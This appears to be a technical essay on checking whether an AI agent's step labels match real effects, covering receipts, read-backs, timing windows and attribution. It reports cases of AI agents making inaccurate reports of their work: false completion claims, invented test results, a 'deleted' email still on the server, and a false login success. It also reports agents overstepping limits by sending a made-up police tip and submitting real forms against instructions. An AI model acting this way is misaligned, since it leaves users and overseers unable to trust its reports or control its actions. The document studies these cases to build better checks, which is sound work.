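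Whether the record supports "emailed" depends on how the checker defined the word before reading the evidence. If it means that the message left the user's account, acceptance by the employer's server is enough. If it means that Dana can read the message, the checker needs at least a delivery report, and preferably her reply. If the record shows only a 202 response and a copy in the Sent folder, the label should be "Submitted the invoice email to Dana; delivery not confirmed", so that the user can decide whether an unpaid invoice justifies a phone call.

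The delivery stages measure only how far a message got. A message can pass every stage with the wrong attachment or recipient, so the checker also has to compare the attachment and full address in the Sent folder with the file and person the user meant.

### Failures behind a success response

An API can return a status code in the 200s even when a request fails. Slack's API, for example, commonly returns code 200 with a body that sets "ok" to false and names the error, such as "channel_not_found". A checker that reads only the status code would treat the label "Posted the update in the sales channel" as supported, even though the update never reached the channel.

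Amazon's storage service, S3, can similarly send a 200 status code before it finishes copying a file. If the copy then fails, the error appears in the body of the response. Both companies document this behaviour. The checker therefore needs a rule for each service specifying which fields in the body indicate success, and it should mark the claim as undetermined if it has only the status code.

One part of a compound action can succeed while another fails. WebDAV, an extension of HTTP for managing files, introduced status code 207 for such cases. The response body gives a separate status for each item, and the overall code does not show whether any particular item succeeded. Other APIs return one success code for the whole batch and list the failures further down in the response. If an agent asks a calendar service to move a meeting and notify eight participants, the record may show the new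 time but only five notifications. The record then supports the first claim in the label "Moved the meeting and told everyone" but contradicts the second.

A read-back, which is a fresh query made after the write, catches many of these failures because it asks for the resulting state instead of relying on the reply to the original request. It works best in the following order:

1. Before the step, query the remote system and record the relevant values.
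2. After the step, send a new query for the particular record, using the identifier from the original response if there is one.
3. Check that the answer comes from the system that holds the data.
4. Compare each claimed field with the returned value, and count the matching records.

The third point is easy to miss because of caches, which store copies of earlier responses to save time. Suppose an agent changes a delivery address and the server rejects the change. If the shop's app has already stored the new address on the phone, a query through the app may return it, and the checker will wrongly support the label. The checker can also contradict a true label if the server has saved the change but a cache between the app and the server still holds the old page.

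*HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), describes some safeguards against outdated responses. A client can ask caches not to reuse a stored response until they have checked it with the original server. An "Age" field in the response implies that it came from a cache without such a check. When a request successfully changes data, the caches it passed through discard their old copies, but a cache on another route may keep its copy. An app's private store of recent data may follow none of these rules, so querying the data through a separate program gives better evidence than looking at the same screen again.

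A fresh read of a record can still differ from what the agent wrote even though the write succeeded. Another user may have edited the record since then, or the service may be slow to copy changes between its servers. RFC 9110 warns that a successful write doesn't guarantee that a later reader will see the change. If a service numbers each version of a record, the checker can compare the version the write created with the version it reads back. Without version numbers, a mismatch may leave the claim undetermined.

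### When another system has the last step

An agent may have to hand off part of a task, for instance by requesting a refund through the billing system or passing a customer to a human colleague. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested what models report in these situations, as part of a study of whether agents can say how far a task has progressed.

StageIF, a controlled test, uses 12 scripted stories about scheduling and customer support. The model receives a fixed history and must report which of four stages the task has reached: waiting for the user, ready to act, one step done, or finished. A program determines the correct stage from the recorded state of the environment before it processes the model's reply. In the paper's example, a user wants a meeting moved and its participants notified. After the first tool call succeeds, the meeting has a new time but nobody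 has told the participants, so a report that the task is complete would be false.

The researchers then withdrew a tool that the model needed for the unfinished step and, at the same time, assigned that step to another system. The task was no closer to completion, but the rate of false completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, each a model with a particular serving configuration.

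Wang and colleagues describe this as the combined effect of both changes, so the rise can't be attributed to the missing tool alone. The models may have used "completed" to mean that their own part was over. That would be reasonable when talking to a colleague, but it would mislead a program or a user who took it to mean that the participants knew about the new time. The experiment doesn't establish which meaning applied.

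The same researchers also added a reporting duty to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Errors on this test often understated progress. For the five deployments that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong but properly formatted mid-task reports named a stage that comes before the agent acts, while only 10–18% claimed completion too early. Some newer deployments were accurate mid-task but tended not to report completion at the end, especially when the task ended with a transfer to a human. These results come from a different test, so they can't serve as a baseline for the 64.4%, but they make it unlikely that models are simply biased toward reporting success.

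The reports in both tests describe the stage of a whole task rather than a single step, so 64.4% is not an error rate for step labels. The result does suggest that a checker should look first at steps where the log shows that the agent passed work to another system. The label for such a step should name the transfer, as in "Asked the calendar service to notify the participants". The label "Notified the participants" needs evidence from the calendar service that it notified them.

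When a result is measurable, reading it back can show whether the agent achieved it. In one τ²-bench run, a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the task done and the program stopped, although the measured speed was only 27.5.

### What a signed receipt adds

An ordinary log entry proves little to someone who doesn't trust the person or program that wrote it. Anyone who can edit the log can add a successful response that never arrived. A signed receipt makes such changes detectable. In a simple form, it contains

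σ = Sign(k, h(q) ‖ h(r) ‖ t)

where q is the request, r is the response, t is the time, h computes a hash, ‖ joins the pieces together and k is a secret key. If someone later changes the recipient in the request or turns an error into a success, the hash no longer matches and the signature fails. A valid receipt shows that a holder of the key vouched for this request, this response and this time.

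The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. If the agent can use the key, it can sign a response it has made up. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the program that runs an agent's tools should sign each call with a key that the language model cannot reach. A checker can then compare the agent's statements with the signed receipts. In the Antigravity case, where the agent admitted inventing its test results, such a system would have had no receipt for the tests.

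Basu's receipts use the same secret key to create and check a signature. That suits a company checking its own agents, but an outsider has to trust the company, because anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. A public-key signature from the remote service avoids this problem, because the service signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. RFC 9421, a standard published in 2024, defines a way to sign chosen parts of an HTTP message, but a service has to choose to use it.

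| Who signs | What a valid receipt establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent made this statement | Whether any call took place |
| The program that runs the tools | That program recorded this request and response | Whether the response was true |
| The remote service | The service gave this response to this request | Whether the service did what it reported |
| The affected party | That party made this confirmation | Whether the confirmation covers every claimed detail |

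A signed receipt is as strong as the API response it records, but no stronger, as evidence of what happened on the remote system. A signed 202 shows only that the server accepted the request for processing, and a signed copy of Slack's "channel_not_found" proves that the call returned an error. If the agent attached the February invoice, the receipt will prove that it did, but not that this was the right invoice.

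Receipts are more useful for checking who sent what and when. If an agent sends two separate requests to pay the same colleague the same amount, two valid receipts would reveal a possible duplicate that a one-line label would omit. A missing receipt proves little if the agent can bypass the signing program by opening its own network connection.

### Why local snapshots can neither show nor undo remote effects

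In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and command-line access, then had other researchers interact with them for two weeks. One researcher told an agent a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually reset its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

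Snapshots of the agent's computer would have appeared to confirm the deletion, because the mail configuration was present before the step and missing after it, and the agent could no longer read the message. Querying the mail provider through another connection would have shown that the label "Deleted the email" was false. The reset also left the agent without working email, which the user would want to know even if the deletion had succeeded.

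Local snapshots can look the same whatever happened on the remote system. At best, they contain traces such as a message in the Sent folder or a stored reply, and the rungs limit how far those traces count as evidence about the remote system.

Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo effects on remote systems. Suppose an agent working in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state can be saved and restored, emails the wrong file to Dana. If the user returns the machine to its state from before that step, the local record of the email disappears, but Dana still has the file. The machine is back in its earlier state while everything outside it remains in the later one, a combination that never existed during the run. A checker that looks only at the restored machine would find no trace of the email.

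Designers of fault-tolerant systems call the problem of handling output that can't be undone the "output commit" problem. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that such a system can return to a saved state after a crash, but this doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Before sending any output, the system must therefore make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, despite any later failure.

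Crash recovery requires saving enough information before a request is sent. An agent's user also has to worry that the agent made a bad choice, which the system would then recover perfectly. The program around the agent can therefore hold outgoing requests until a person or a checker approves them, just as a mail program can hold a message in Drafts. It can also store its record of each outgoing request and reply outside the part of the machine that a restore would overwrite. Otherwise, undoing the local work also destroys the evidence of what the agent did elsewhere, and a replay may send the request again.

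After an output has been sent, the user usually remedies a mistake by taking another action, such as emailing Dana a correction, cancelling an order or asking for a refund. If the user emails Dana a correction, the label "Undid the email" would be false, because Dana has now received two messages. An accurate label would be "Emailed Dana a correction".

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI agent sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The agent's developer took more than two months to notice this remote effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents but does not name the organizations involved. Most of the details about the Philadelphia incident come from police and news reports.

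Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice, explains that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips.

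The message began, "I may have information regarding this case." It then claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, according to iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*. The page contained no description of a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The company added that further analysis might change this view.

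The agent sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated testing. Lior writes that the company found it while reviewing its own test records. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October according to the police statement, or on 8 October according to Lior.

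The police system had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the unit that vets such information. On the ladder, the tip reached the server but not its intended recipients. These facts would support a label such as "Submitted a tip through the police website" but contradict "Gave detectives information about the case", because the tip never reached detectives and contained no real information.

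Neither side's records alone could have established all this. Anthropic's test records contained the submission but could not show what the police did with it. The police had the message and the spam flag, but the form's optional name and contact fields were blank. The tip asked the police to get in touch without saying how, so even a detective who took it seriously could not have confirmed receipt or asked the sender a question.

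Anthropic judged that the incidents it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". In this case, that was partly because of the spam filter, which the agent did not control. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also objected to an AI system presenting made-up information as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide. An accurate label, such as "Sent an invented witness tip to a live police website", would have given a reviewer reason to stop the test in July. The label "Completed the sample form" would have been true in a narrow sense but would not have alerted the reviewer to the problem.

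Visa applications are another example of submissions that were sent but not accepted. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 applications through a public form. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them. A label reporting 20 submissions could be accurate, but a user who read "Applied for 20 visas" might expect 20 decisions.

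The checker needs to know which system received a form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an evaluation in which a research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the form on the real website instead. The label "Submitted the practice form" would fit the instructions, and a screenshot of the completed form might look right, but the web address in the network log would contradict the label.

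Search Engine Journal reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The buttons on a page don't always show which click will make the server act. For a label such as "Filled in the form and stopped before submitting it", the checker should therefore examine every request that sent the form's contents to the server, along with the replies, and query the service for a new record.

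## Effects that arrive later or do not last

A checker can get the wrong answer by querying the right system at the wrong time. An invoice email may bounce twenty minutes after the mail service accepted it. A setting that the agent changed may revert before the user next opens the program.

The observation window is the period after a step during which a checker looks for its effects. Suppose the step ends at time 0, its effect appears at time a and disappears at time b. A single check at time c finds the effect only if a ≤ c < b, which allows two errors:

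- If c < a, the checker looks too early and misses a real effect. An order that a shop takes eight seconds to record is missing from its database after three.
- If c < b but the user needs the effect to last beyond b, the checker stops too early and accepts an effect that vanishes.

Delaying a single check makes it less likely to miss a late effect, but the effect may still be undone after the check. The observation window should therefore last until the effect appears, and then for as long as the label implies the effect will hold. A moment is enough for "Opened the File menu", but most readers of "Saved the invoice" will expect the file to be there next week.

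Researchers who monitor running software let a monitor give a final verdict only if nothing that happens later could change it, as *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) treats any record as the beginning of a run that could continue forever, and discusses a logic with a third value for claims that need further states. The rule on final verdicts affects two kinds of claim in opposite ways.

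| Claim | Can the record so far support it? | Can the record so far contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The email reaches Dana at some point" | Yes, once it arrives | No, because it may still arrive |
| "The file stays in the folder" | No, because it may still disappear | Yes, once it is gone |

A claim about a delayed or lasting effect can be checked if it includes a time limit. For example, after an hour, a checker with a complete record can tell whether the email reached Dana's server within that hour and whether the file stayed in the folder throughout it.

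### The invoice email over half an hour

In this invented continuation of the invoice log, the mail service accepts the message immediately, but a failure notice arrives twenty minutes later. "Emailed it to Dana" here means the message reached her address.

| Time | New record | "Submitted the email for sending" | "Emailed it to Dana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:55 | The agent clicks Send | Undetermined | Undetermined |
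| 14:02:56 | The webmail service accepts the message | Supported | Undetermined |
| 14:10:00 | None | Supported | Undetermined |
| 14:22:56 | A notice reports that Dana's mailbox is full | Supported | Contradicted |
| 14:31:00 | The agent sends the invoice again, and a report confirms delivery | Supported | Contradicted for the first email |

When a mail server accepts a message, this means only that it will try to deliver it, and seven minutes without a failure notice is little further evidence that the message arrived. Under the mail standard RFC 5321, servers should generally keep trying for at least four or five days before giving up, so a failure notice could arrive the following week.

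A verdict therefore needs a time stamp. The display could read "Submitted the invoice email to Dana at 14:02; delivery not confirmed as of 14:10", where the first time is when the step happened and the second is when the checker last ran. Without the second time, a user who opens the list at 15:00 can't tell whether the checker has run again since the notice arrived.

### What a checker can do about a late effect

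Many effects settle within seconds. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes an interface that gives an agent a diff after each action. Its instructions include a warning that some changes, such as a slow dialog, arrive after the action has returned, so an empty diff may only mean the dialog has not opened yet.

Software testers know this problem from "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code is the same. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), asynchronous waits caused the failures in 18 of 53 repaired tests, often because the test did not wait properly for an operation to finish. The easiest repair is a longer delay. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) describes a project that raised one delay from three seconds to ten because loading could take longer than three seconds on a busy machine. This made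 failures rarer, but the test will still fail if an operation takes more than ten seconds, and it now waits the full ten seconds even when the operation finishes sooner.

It is usually better to wait for a condition, such as the appearance of a new order number, with a time limit in case it never comes. The condition must fit the claimed effect, since a page can stop changing while the server is still working. Page conditions can also be unreliable. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) traced 34 flaky tests to calls that depended on page elements and 15 to calls that waited for a set time. These counts don't show which method fails more often, because the study collected only flaky tests.

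The choice of waiting method matters more when the wait is long. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in simulated web applications, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable post appears. Some agents could only sleep for a chosen time and look again, while others had a tool that waited for a condition on the page. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% with the sleep tool, at a cost of $4.65, and 69% with the waiting tool, at a cost of $0.48. These agents were watching for events rather than checking labels, but a checker that has to watch a page faces the same costs.

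Longer jobs, such as exporting a large archive, often have a status that the checker can poll, or read at intervals, to see whether the job is waiting, running, finished or failed. If it polls every p seconds, it detects the result up to p seconds late, and p/2 seconds late on average. It can start with short intervals and lengthen them as the job goes on. A "finished" status shows only that the job ended, so to verify the label "Exported all 400 records", the checker still has to count the records in the exported file.

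Some services report the result through a callback, a message sent to an address that the client supplied in advance. Callbacks make constant polling unnecessary, but they can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. A checker should therefore read the result back when a callback arrives, and poll the service if none arrives in time. It also has to match the callback to the original request. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests agents that can switch to another task while a tool call is pending, so a late result may appear in the log among unrelated steps.

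For a scheduled action, the checker should test whether the schedule exists. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Dana an invoice on Monday at 9:00, and on Friday the agent labels a step "Scheduled the invoice email for Monday at 9:00". The checker can look up the scheduled message and compare its time, time zone, recipient and attachment with the request. Dana won't have the email on Friday, but this is no evidence against the label. If the mail service fails on Monday, the Friday label remains true, though the label "Sent the invoice on Monday" would be false. Similarly, for a triggered action, the label "Set up a rule that forwards invoices to Dana" is a claim about the rule, which the checker can read in the mail settings even if no invoice has arrived yet.

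Other consequences depend on people. An agent can invite Dana to a meeting, but only Dana can accept. The label should be only "Invited Dana", and her answer, if she gives one, should be a separate entry. The checker must also handle cases where she never answers. SentinelBench includes 20 tasks in which the expected event doesn't happen, and an agent passes only if it is still working or watching when the simulation ends. Maldaner and colleagues added them partly because an agent could otherwise succeed on many tasks by always announcing the event shortly before the end. Similarly, a checker that marked every claim as supported when its time ran out would look accurate if most effects eventually arrived.

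Some of these tasks, such as waiting for "100 more likes", also depend on a starting value. The checker has to record that value at the time of the step, because it may be gone when the late effect is due.

### EchoPath's four outcomes

A yes-or-no verdict can't represent an effect that may still arrive. The step verifier in *EchoPath* has four outcomes, including "pending". It uses these outcomes to help an agent decide what to do next, so a display must convert them before applying them to a label that claims a finished effect.

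| Outcome | When EchoPath's instructions call for it | Verdict on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected result is visible, or other evidence proves it | Supported, if the expected result is the claimed effect |
| Progressed | The interface has moved toward the goal, for example by opening a download dialog | Contradicted if a necessary action is still missing, otherwise undetermined |
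| Pending | The operation seems to be settling and nothing clearly blocks it | Undetermined, with another check due |
| Blocked | The screen is unchanged, the wrong window is in the way, or there is an error or other direct evidence of failure | Contradicted if the evidence shows failure, otherwise undetermined |

The definitions of "pending" and "blocked" can conflict, because a slow save may leave the screen unchanged for its first few seconds and the instructions list an unchanged screen as a sign of a blocked step. The risk of confusing them is greater because EchoPath waits only a short settling interval before it takes the second screenshot, and its planning model has to predict what will be visible in "the very next screenshot". The separate check of the whole goal returns only true or false, so it has no pending outcome. EchoPath's experiments test how well it retrieves and replays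 stored procedures, so they provide no error rate for the four outcomes.

"Pending" works best as a note attached to the label "undetermined", along with the time of the next check and a final deadline. Without a deadline, a claim could stay pending for months. When the deadline passes, the note should change to "not confirmed" so the user knows that no further check is coming.

The checking program should set the "pending" status from the records rather than ask the agent for it. In a study of progress reports by Wang and colleagues, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 named the correct stage of a telecom support task at 90.6–99.4% of checkpoints before they acted and at 87.3–88.9% after the task was complete, but at only 5.8–11.5% when they had changed something and not yet finished. Most of their wrong reports named an earlier stage, so the models usually treated the task as unfinished but did not report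 that they had already changed something. The middle stage in that study usually meant that the agent had more to do, whereas "pending" means that the agent has acted and the effect is still to come, but both require a model to separate what has already happened from what remains.

### Revising a verdict

When the failure notice arrives at 14:22:56, the checker has to decide which of its earlier verdicts to change. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. A main agent hands parts of a task to subagents and continues working, so their results can arrive after it has already drawn conclusions.

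In their opening example, one subagent reports that a software project's tests pass, and another then cleans up the code. The report was true of the old code but does not show that the new code passes, and the main agent gets no warning that the report is out of date. A label such as "All tests pass" therefore needs to give the version tested, or at least the time of the test.

For each of its 200 tasks, the benchmark has a hidden list of what the main agent must change, preserve, avoid and verify again, along with the result that must hold at the end. The first four items also suit a checker that has just received the failure notice:

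- Change the verdict on "emailed it to Dana" to "contradicted".
- Preserve the verdict on "saved the March invoice to the Finance folder", which doesn't depend on the email.
- Avoid treating a second copy of the same notice as a second failure.
- Verify again any label that relied on delivery, such as "Told the accounts team that Dana has the invoice".

The order in which records arrive can also mislead a checker. In one task, an old purchase offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement at $42, and the agent should keep the new agreement. A label checker should likewise compare when events happened, since the last record to arrive may describe an older state.

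Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, with half the score based on how they responded and half on the final result. The average was lowest when a report arrived twice (8.6) and when a subagent failed (12.2). Zeng and colleagues also told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result, which raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. These results suggest that the checker should store which verdicts depend on which records, instead of leaving a model to work that out each time something new arrives. However, the benchmark tests how agents act on late results, so it doesn't show how well a program would revise labels.

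A revision should add to the history rather than overwrite it. In Async-RBench, a later repair can raise the score for the final result, but it doesn't cancel the penalty for a prohibited action. Similarly, Dana has the invoice after the second attempt at 14:31, but the first email still failed. If the checker changed the original verdict back to "supported", a user reading the history might think that Dana had received the invoice twice.

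### Repairs that last less than a second

An effect can also appear on time and then vanish. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that asks agents to repair faults in running business applications. To test whether a false report could get past their verifier, the researchers changed one task so that no repair could last. A process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

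In 11 of 17 runs on the modified task, the agent falsely reported that it had repaired the fault. According to the logs, each false report followed a test write to the database that had succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. The verifier's own tests of the service rejected all 11 of these reports. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported that the fault remained. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

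Fu and colleagues present this as evidence about their verifier, not about agents. They used one agent configuration and a deliberately impossible task, so 11 in 17 doesn't estimate how often agents misreport ordinary work. The agents also wrote final reports on a repair, not step labels. The case is still useful for anyone designing a state check, because the agents ran a real test and it passed.

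The timing explains how. Suppose the fault returns exactly once a second and the agent's repair comes at a random point in that cycle. If the agent tests the database d seconds after the repair, the test passes with probability

P(pass) = 1 − d for d ≤ 1, and 0 for d > 1

A test after 0.2 seconds passes 80% of the time, while a test after two seconds always fails unless the agent has repaired the fault again. One later check would have been enough here, but a checker seldom knows in advance how long a fault will take to return. Several checks spread over a longer window can catch faults that return after a second, ten seconds or a minute.

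Repeated checks also help when a system keeps switching between working and failing. If it works a fraction q of the time, one check at a random moment passes with probability q, and k independent checks all pass with probability qᵏ. For a system that works 80% of the time, ten independent checks all pass only about 11% of the time.

This calculation fails if the checks recur at the same interval as the fault. Two of the Incident-Arena tasks involve stalls that recur every minute. A checker that runs exactly once a minute could fall between stalls every time and miss them all, so it should vary the interval between checks or monitor the service continuously.

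Fu and colleagues combine continued monitoring with attempts to undo the repair. After the agent stops, the verifier measures errors and delays for 180 seconds while simulated users keep working. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the cause of the fault again. For a label such as "Fixed the connection limit", a restart can reveal within a minute that the agent changed only the running program and not its saved configuration. Monitoring alone would not show this until the next restart, which might be weeks away.

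Both timing errors were common in the main experiment of 3,000 runs. In 782 failed runs, the repair held when the agent declared it complete but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. A run could count in both groups. Sometimes the correct fix had not yet taken effect, for instance because a backlog was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage that the agent still had to clear.

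Waiting alone did not make agents more successful. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough runs to compare, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that waited at least five minutes. Part of the reason is that many agents kept making changes. After a complete fix, runs with no further changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for runs with more changes. A checker should therefore use read-only checks during the observation window wherever it can, since a test that alters the system may disrupt the effect it is meant to confirm.

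Even if every check passes, the checks support a claim only about the period they covered. If a repaired database runs for three minutes without an error, the accurate wording is "The database accepted writes throughout the three minutes after the repair", because a weekly job could still restore the old setting on Sunday.

### True after step 3, false at the end

Sometimes the agent itself undoes the effect. In September 2026, a developer published an experiment in which browser agents had to log in to a practice website. After the agent stopped, a separate program checked whether the page's "Login" link had changed to "Logout", which meant that login had succeeded.

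One model, Llama-3.3-70B, often entered the user name and password and clicked Login, all correctly. It noted that the Logout link proved the login had worked, then clicked that link, which logged it out. It then reported success, in one run citing the Login link that had just reappeared. Such false reports occurred in 34 of 89 runs.

This is one author's work and nobody has replicated it. The rate was 38% overall but ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions, and the author can't run more sessions because the company that served the model has since withdrawn it. Two other models passed the same task in all 20 of their runs. The 38% rate is therefore weak evidence about agents in general, but the sequence of events shows why a label checker needs to specify the moment each claim refers to.

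| Statement | After step 3 | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: "Logged in" | True | The login happened but no longer holds |
| Step 4: "Confirmed that the login worked" | Not yet written | Misleading, because the click also logged the agent out |
| Final report: "The login was successful" | Not yet written | False if it means that the user is now logged in |

The first and last pages both show a Login link, so a checker that compared only those two might wrongly conclude that step 3 had failed. A checker that looked only after step 3 would miss the later logout. Snapshots before and after every step show both the login and the logout, but the checker still has to test each effect that should last again when the task ends.

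The developer's separate check was right to fail these runs, because the user had asked to be logged in when the run ended. Labeling step 3 as failed too would blame the wrong action and send anyone investigating to the password field. A list of steps can instead show "Logged in (true after step 3, undone by step 4)", which directs them to the click on Logout.

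## Deciding which step caused a change, and what replay can show

The logout in the login experiment had an obvious cause, because only the agent was using the browser. On an ordinary computer, other programs and people make changes while the agent works. A before-and-after diff shows what changed during a step, but a label such as "Saved the invoice" also implies that the step caused the change. Attribution means deciding which step, if any, caused a change.

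### What changed and what the step changed

As before, S₀ and S₁ are the states before and after a step. Let S₁* be the state the environment would have been in at the time of S₁ if the agent had not taken the step. A minus sign between two states stands for the list of differences between them.

- Observed change: S₁ − S₀
- Effect of the step: S₁ − S₁*

The two lists are sure to match only if nothing would have changed without the step, so that S₁* = S₀.

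Suppose a sync program keeps the Finance folder identical on several computers. While the agent saves the March invoice, the program downloads Travel_costs.xlsx, which a colleague has just added. Later, the colleague deletes the January invoice by mistake, and the user asks the agent to pause syncing before the deletion reaches this computer.

| Step and file | S₀ | S₁ | S₁* | Observed change | Effect of the step |
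|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the invoice: Invoice_March.docx | Absent | Present | Absent | Added | Added |
| Save the invoice: Travel_costs.xlsx | Absent | Present | Present | Added | None |
| Pause syncing: Invoice_January.docx | Present | Present | Absent | None | Kept |

A checker that used only the observed change would attribute the travel spreadsheet to the agent. It would also find no evidence for the label "Kept the January invoice from being deleted", because the folder's diff is empty. A wider diff would include the changed sync setting, but not the deletion that the setting prevented.

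Counting the files shows how the two comparisons are related. The folder held two files before the save and four after it, and would have held three without it:

4 − 2 = (4 − 3) + (3 − 2)

The observed change of two files is the step's effect plus the change that would have happened anyway.

No snapshot of the run can record S₁*, because the agent did take the step. A checker has to estimate that state by running the computer again, or infer the cause from other records.

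### Three baselines from research on side effects

AI researchers faced the same problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects, meaning disruptions that the task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that lose reward when they disturb their surroundings. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

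r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here d measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. Relative reachability is one choice of d, which measures how many states the agent can no longer reach compared with the baseline. For attribution, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of d, because it determines which changes count as the agent's.

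| Baseline | Symbol | The actual state is compared with | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The state before the run | Included once they appear, along with changes made by others |
| No action at all | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The present state if the agent had done nothing since the start | Included once they appear, but not tied to a step |
| No action at this step | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The present state if the agent had taken every earlier step and then done nothing | Missed, unless the comparison continues after the step |

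Krakovna et al. tested the baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it unless the agent intervenes. The starting-state baseline counts the eaten sushi as a disturbance. Under two of the three distance measures, agents trained with this baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A label checker makes the same mistake as the baseline when it attributes the colleague's spreadsheet to the agent.

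In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is intact before and after the rescue, so a diff of its condition shows no change. Comparison with either no-action baseline shows the effect, because the vase breaks if the agent never acts.

However, the two no-action baselines led to different behaviour. When the baseline was no action at all, the saved vase continued to count as a difference, so some agents put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Comparing with no action at this step avoided that, because the penalty applied only once. This comparison also fits a step label best, because a step label describes one step and takes the earlier ones as given. A final report about the whole task is closer to a comparison with no action at all.

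The step-by-step baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the comparison made immediately after the action doesn't show the breakage because the vase is still intact. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the earlier action, so the vase breaks there too and the later comparison doesn't show the breakage either.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both versions of the world run on without further action and compare them at later moments. Let A(k) be the state k moments after the step if the agent then does nothing. Let B(k) be the state at the same moment if the agent had skipped the step as well. The effect after a delay of k is:

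A(k) − B(k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose an agent creates a rule at 14:00 that moves old invoices to an archive at 18:00. At 14:01 the only difference between A and B is the rule, but by 18:01 A has the invoices in the archive and B still has them in the Finance folder. The researchers gave later differences less weight. This weighting is unnecessary for checking labels, but the observation window must be long enough to include 18:00.

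Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so spilling the coffee while driving would not count as a side effect. Similarly, if a website discards an unfinished form when the user is inactive, a step that wrongly clears the form may appear to have no effect, because the text would have disappeared anyway. The checker could instead use a baseline in which the agent keeps the session open but leaves the form alone.

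In these experiments, the researchers also had a perfect model of the simulated worlds, so they could calculate what would have happened without an action. Nobody has such a model of a real computer and the services it uses.

### Identifiers, accounts and timing

Records that the computer or a server already keeps can often identify the cause without a second run.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
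|---|---|---|
| Process identifier on a file write | Which running program wrote the file | The program may have acted for the user or another program |
| Request identifier in a server's records | Which request led to the change | A retry may have a new identifier |
| User account in a server log | Whose login made the change | The agent often shares the user's account |
| Timing | Which steps came too late to be the cause | Unrelated changes can happen within the same second |

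A process identifier is the number an operating system gives to a running program. In the invoice example, it would show that the word processor wrote Invoice_March.docx and the sync program wrote Travel_costs.xlsx. The checker should also store the program's name and start time, because the system reuses the numbers after programs close.

Request identifiers can link a change in a remote system to the step that caused it. If the agent's log and a shop's order record contain the same identifier, the checker can connect the order to a particular click. An account name is less specific, because the user may be placing orders from a phone while the agent works. Giving the agent its own account or access key removes that ambiguity.

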